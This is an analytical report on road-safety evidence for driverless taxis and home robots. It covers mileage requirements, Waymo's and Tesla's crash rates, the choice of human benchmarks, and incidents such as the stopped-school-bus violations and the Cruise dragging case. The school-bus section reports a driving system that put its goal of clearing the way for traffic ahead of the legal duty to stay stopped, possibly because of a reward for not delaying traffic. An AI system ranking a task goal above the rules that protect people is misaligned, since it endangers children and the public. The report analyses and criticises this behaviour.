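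Evidence from real-world use is also poorest for homes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and that standards had fallen behind the technology. The Commission's study of machinery accidents relies mainly on workplace data. Its contractor tried to add other accidents from the European Injury Database, but the data structures were incompatible. A rise in injuries from home robots could therefore fail to show up in the data the Commission uses to decide which machines need outside assessment.

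Calculating an injury rate also requires counting the hours that robots spend near people. To show with 95% confidence that a humanoid injures somebody less than once in 100,000 such hours, a maker would need about 300,000 hours without an injury. A trial of 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months. China aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units. Working the same hours, 10,000 robots would provide 20 million hours a year. One injury per 100,000 hours would then mean 200 injuries a year, enough to compare models and tasks if the authorities recorded both the injuries and the hours.

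## What has driverless service on public roads shown about safety?

Driverless taxis, unlike home robots, have a public record of injuries and distance driven. Most of it comes from Waymo, whose cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets. The record is still too short to show whether they reduce deaths, and other companies publish too little data for the same comparison. Crash rates also leave out faults that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus when no child is in the way.

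### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as people. Let F be the probability of a death in one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that a fleet without a death is no worse than human drivers, n must be so large that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without one:

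$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}$$

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

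Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at about 220 million in March. Tesla's one million miles without a safety monitor are about 0.4% of Waymo's June total.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, two of them before the end of June:

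- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding SUV hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. One person died, in what Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle, as described in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*.
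- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

Westword reports that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. They still belong in the count, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was not at fault.

The required mileage also depends on how human deaths are counted. Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles. A larger correction would lower it. A national rate counts a crash between two cars once, but a fleet's rate includes every crash that involves one of its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance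 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted human crashes the same way as a fleet's. In four areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths.

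A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raises a more basic objection, that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car before it drives on public roads. No developer would release a car without other evidence that it was safe. If simulation and track tests justified as much confidence as 100 million miles without a death, for example, the car would need only 175 million more miles. But it is hard to decide how much confidence those tests justify, since an inaccurate simulator could make a dangerous car look safe.

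### Waymo's own comparison

Less serious crashes are common enough to give clearer results. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order. Its benchmark for human drivers comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's count includes crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to people inside or outside its cars.

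| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The estimate for all injury crashes is more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. The 95% interval for that reduction, which accounts only for chance, is about 79% to 85%.

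Results for single cities can look more certain than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's cars were in 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65, and 8 involving motorcyclists, compared with 43. On these figures, Waymo meets the European expert group's standard that automated cars should not increase the risk to any category of road user.

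The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 expected, and they made up nearly half of its injury crashes. By contrast, it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. Avoiding a collision is harder for a driverless car when another vehicle runs into it. But some of the rear-end crashes may result from the needless braking that ITF warned about.

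### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues used a different method to make crash data for driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact with a driverless car, but people rarely call the police over a scratched bumper. The researchers read the description of each crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes, or 22%.

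Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, although the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

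Some of the detailed results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there, and the exact interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The study also found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes. Waymo's later, larger count is better evidence for both rates.

The main weakness of this method is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Federal records showed some police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers classed as too minor to report, 42% of those in the "maybe" group and 68% of those in the "yes" group. If these shares also hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes instead of 64. That would be about 1.65 per million miles, still 59% below the human rate.

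*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash descriptions from every company that files them, which doesn't require mileage data. In 26 of the crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Jang therefore used the damage records to compare rear-end crashes. Among those that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, about one driverless car hit another vehicle for every eight that were hit, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one.

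Jang also found that the share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This is consistent with Waymo's low number of intersection crashes, although the share of one crash type cannot show how often the cars crash overall.

### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71 and reports a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27. They counted only police-recorded crashes across the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to dangerous streets and adds an estimate for unreported injuries. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction would be about 47%. That figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it mixes two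 definitions of a crash and ignores where Waymo drives.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate over all five cities would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74%. In September, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which is the number of expected crashes minus the number that happened. The same subtraction gives about 510 if it uses only crashes known to the police. Some adjustment is justified because people do leave injuries unreported, but no one has measured how large it should be in each city.

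The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on present traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver requires a different comparison. In the earlier invented example, removing the worst drivers cut the crash rate by a third. The same cut here would lower the human injury rate to about 2.51, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower.

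Another objection is that many of the driverless cars are empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes examined by Teoh and colleagues had nobody inside. Jang measured the effect among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of the human-driven crashes and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 43.8% and the gap fell to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

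Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good answer about the number of serious collisions, but it does not show how many injuries the same driving would cause if every car carried a passenger.

*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) criticises the IIHS study for its small sample, 50 million Waymo miles compared with 222 billion human miles. The sample size is a problem for findings about deaths and single cities. But the 64 crashes in the Waymo group are enough to detect a difference of 68%, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the number of crashes in the smaller group. Using an earlier result of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, Waymo shows that once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, making it larger hardly changes the uncertainty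 interval.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined the causes of 78 crashes involving driverless cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. This supports the statistical results, though the reviewer also worked from Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

### Tesla's Austin service

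Tesla's service in Austin had 14 crashes in the federal database by February 2026, according to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*. Tesla later raised the reported severity of one of them. It often withholds crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot sort the crashes as Teoh and colleagues did.

An outside estimate put the distance at about 800,000 miles, which gives 17.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 57,000. The obvious comparison is with the 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers in Austin. But some of Tesla's 14 may have been too minor for anyone to call the police, and the result depends on how many:

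| Tesla crashes serious enough to count | Rate per million miles | 95% interval | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 14 | 17.5 | 9.6–29.4 | 5.0 times |
| 7 | 8.8 | 3.5–18.0 | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.8–11.0 | 1.1 times |

The last row uses roughly the 22% share from the IIHS study. That share is probably too low for Tesla, whose service began just after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor contacts. The evidence therefore suggests a rate higher than the human one, but does not show how much higher.

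A comparison with Waymo avoids part of this problem because both companies file the same kind of report. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes of any severity in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate was more than twice as high, even though it reported under a rule that covered fewer minor crashes. The lower end of Tesla's interval, 9.6 per million, is also above Waymo's rate. This result would change if the estimate of 800,000 miles for Tesla were far too low.

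For most of that period, Tesla's cars in Austin also carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented other crashes, so the rate reflects the software and the monitor together. Tesla's estimate of the average US driver's crash rate counts only major collisions. It would not be a fair benchmark, because some of the 14 crashes were not major.

The million miles that Tesla's cars drove without a monitor could have provided a cleaner test. Driving 860,000 miles in Austin without a police-reportable crash would have been enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate of such crashes was below that of human drivers. Outsiders would need the mileage for each city and a description of every crash to apply this test, and Tesla could publish both.

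### The stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May. The Austin school district had documented 19 such cases by late November. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

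The cars had usually detected the bus and slowed or stopped before moving off again. Waymo's explanation, quoted in the CarComplaints article *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, was that two aims had conflicted. The company had designed the system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, so a waiting car could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. That aim is normally reasonable, but here the system put it ahead of the legal duty to stay stopped, which protects children.

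The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November. Atlanta's count starts in May, so the fault may predate the recalled software, or there may have been more than one cause.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a voluntary recall of just over 3,000 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But by 1 December, Austin's count of incidents had reached 20. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but a district spokesperson said the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

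A case in January 2026 had a different immediate cause, an error by a remote assistant. A Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers do not set a high standard here. But the case shows that a remote assistant's error can lead a car that has cautiously stopped to drive on illegally. A second check, such as requiring the car to wait whenever it detects an extended stop arm, might have prevented the violation.

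In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency also wants to identify the causes of the later cases, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

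Both accounts can be true if the first update failed and later changes worked. Austin recorded about three violations every two weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, ten weeks of the spring term would have produced about 15, so the absence of citations suggests a real improvement. It is still weak evidence that the problem is gone, because few school buses run in summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. NHTSA could learn more by asking how many stopped school buses the cars had met since March and what the cars did each time.

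None of these violations is known to have injured anyone, so they don't affect Waymo's injury rate. The rate also leaves out other problems, such as delays to emergency vehicles. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). The federal order covers crashes, so its data rarely include such a delay, even if it causes a patient's death.

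### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between that car and the one in front. A tall SUV had hidden her from the Waymo. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo said, in a statement reproduced in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit her at about 22 km/h (14 mph), as bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* reports. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's fast reaction made the impact much less severe.

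But the estimate assumes that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. With the response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s² used in the earlier example of a child behind a van, a car still moving at 6 mph needs another 45 centimetres to stop. Approaching at 16 mph instead of 17 would have shortened the stop by at least that much. The car's real response time and braking may have been different, but when a collision happens near the end of a hard stop, a slightly lower initial speed would have made the impact much slower.

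BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for those surroundings, which is a better test than its reaction time alone. The NTSB's investigation was still open in March. Waymo has not announced a change to its software in response.

### Other failures on the road

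Waymo's cars have also driven into floodwater and closed roadworks. An article on the Albanian news site albeu.com, *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), reports a recall in June 2026 over the roadworks, and says California barred the cars from its freeways in November after some had entered closed sections. If so, the recall did not fully solve the problem. A detailed map alone cannot prevent such errors, because it still shows a lane that workers have closed or water has covered.

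Avride, another developer of driverless taxis, faces a complaint of "inappropriate assertiveness". Requiring larger gaps in traffic before a car merges or turns usually makes it less assertive, but the car then waits longer and may brake more often in front of other drivers. Waymo's cars are still involved in rear-end crashes, which is a reason to measure both waiting and braking after any such change.

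The most serious earlier case involved Cruise, owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because the system did not detect that a person was underneath. Cruise recalled its software to change what the cars did after a collision. It ended driverless operations that month, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi programme.

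Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars. Without published mileage, they could not calculate whether the cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

### What belongs to reinforcement learning?

No public record separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the rest of the system. Waymo's low crash rate also depends on its sensors, maps, validation layer, remote assistants, vehicle maintenance and choice of streets. Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the two companies differ in their sensors and service areas as well as their training.

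Waymo also combines the results of all its software releases. More than a third of its rider-only miles come from the first half of 2026, and some of the rest come from versions it replaced long ago. The combined average could hide an update that made the driving worse. One or more of the recalled releases may have done so near school buses.

To measure the reinforcement stage's effect directly, a company would have to randomly assign cars on the same streets to software with or without that stage. Suppose the cars with it had Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and removing it changed the rate by a fifth. The company would need about 500 million miles with each version, nearly four times Waymo's whole record, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the stage does improve safety, the miles driven without it would put people at extra risk. Simulated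 tests such as those of CLEAR and *World Engine* avoid that risk, but their results depend on the simulator.

Investigations of single failures have not shown which part of the driving system was responsible either. In the school-bus cases, Waymo explained the goal behind the car's behavior but not where that goal came from. It could have come from a reward for not delaying other traffic, recordings of people making way for buses, or a rule that an engineer wrote. Each would need a different correction, so knowing the source would help NHTSA judge whether the next update is likely to work.
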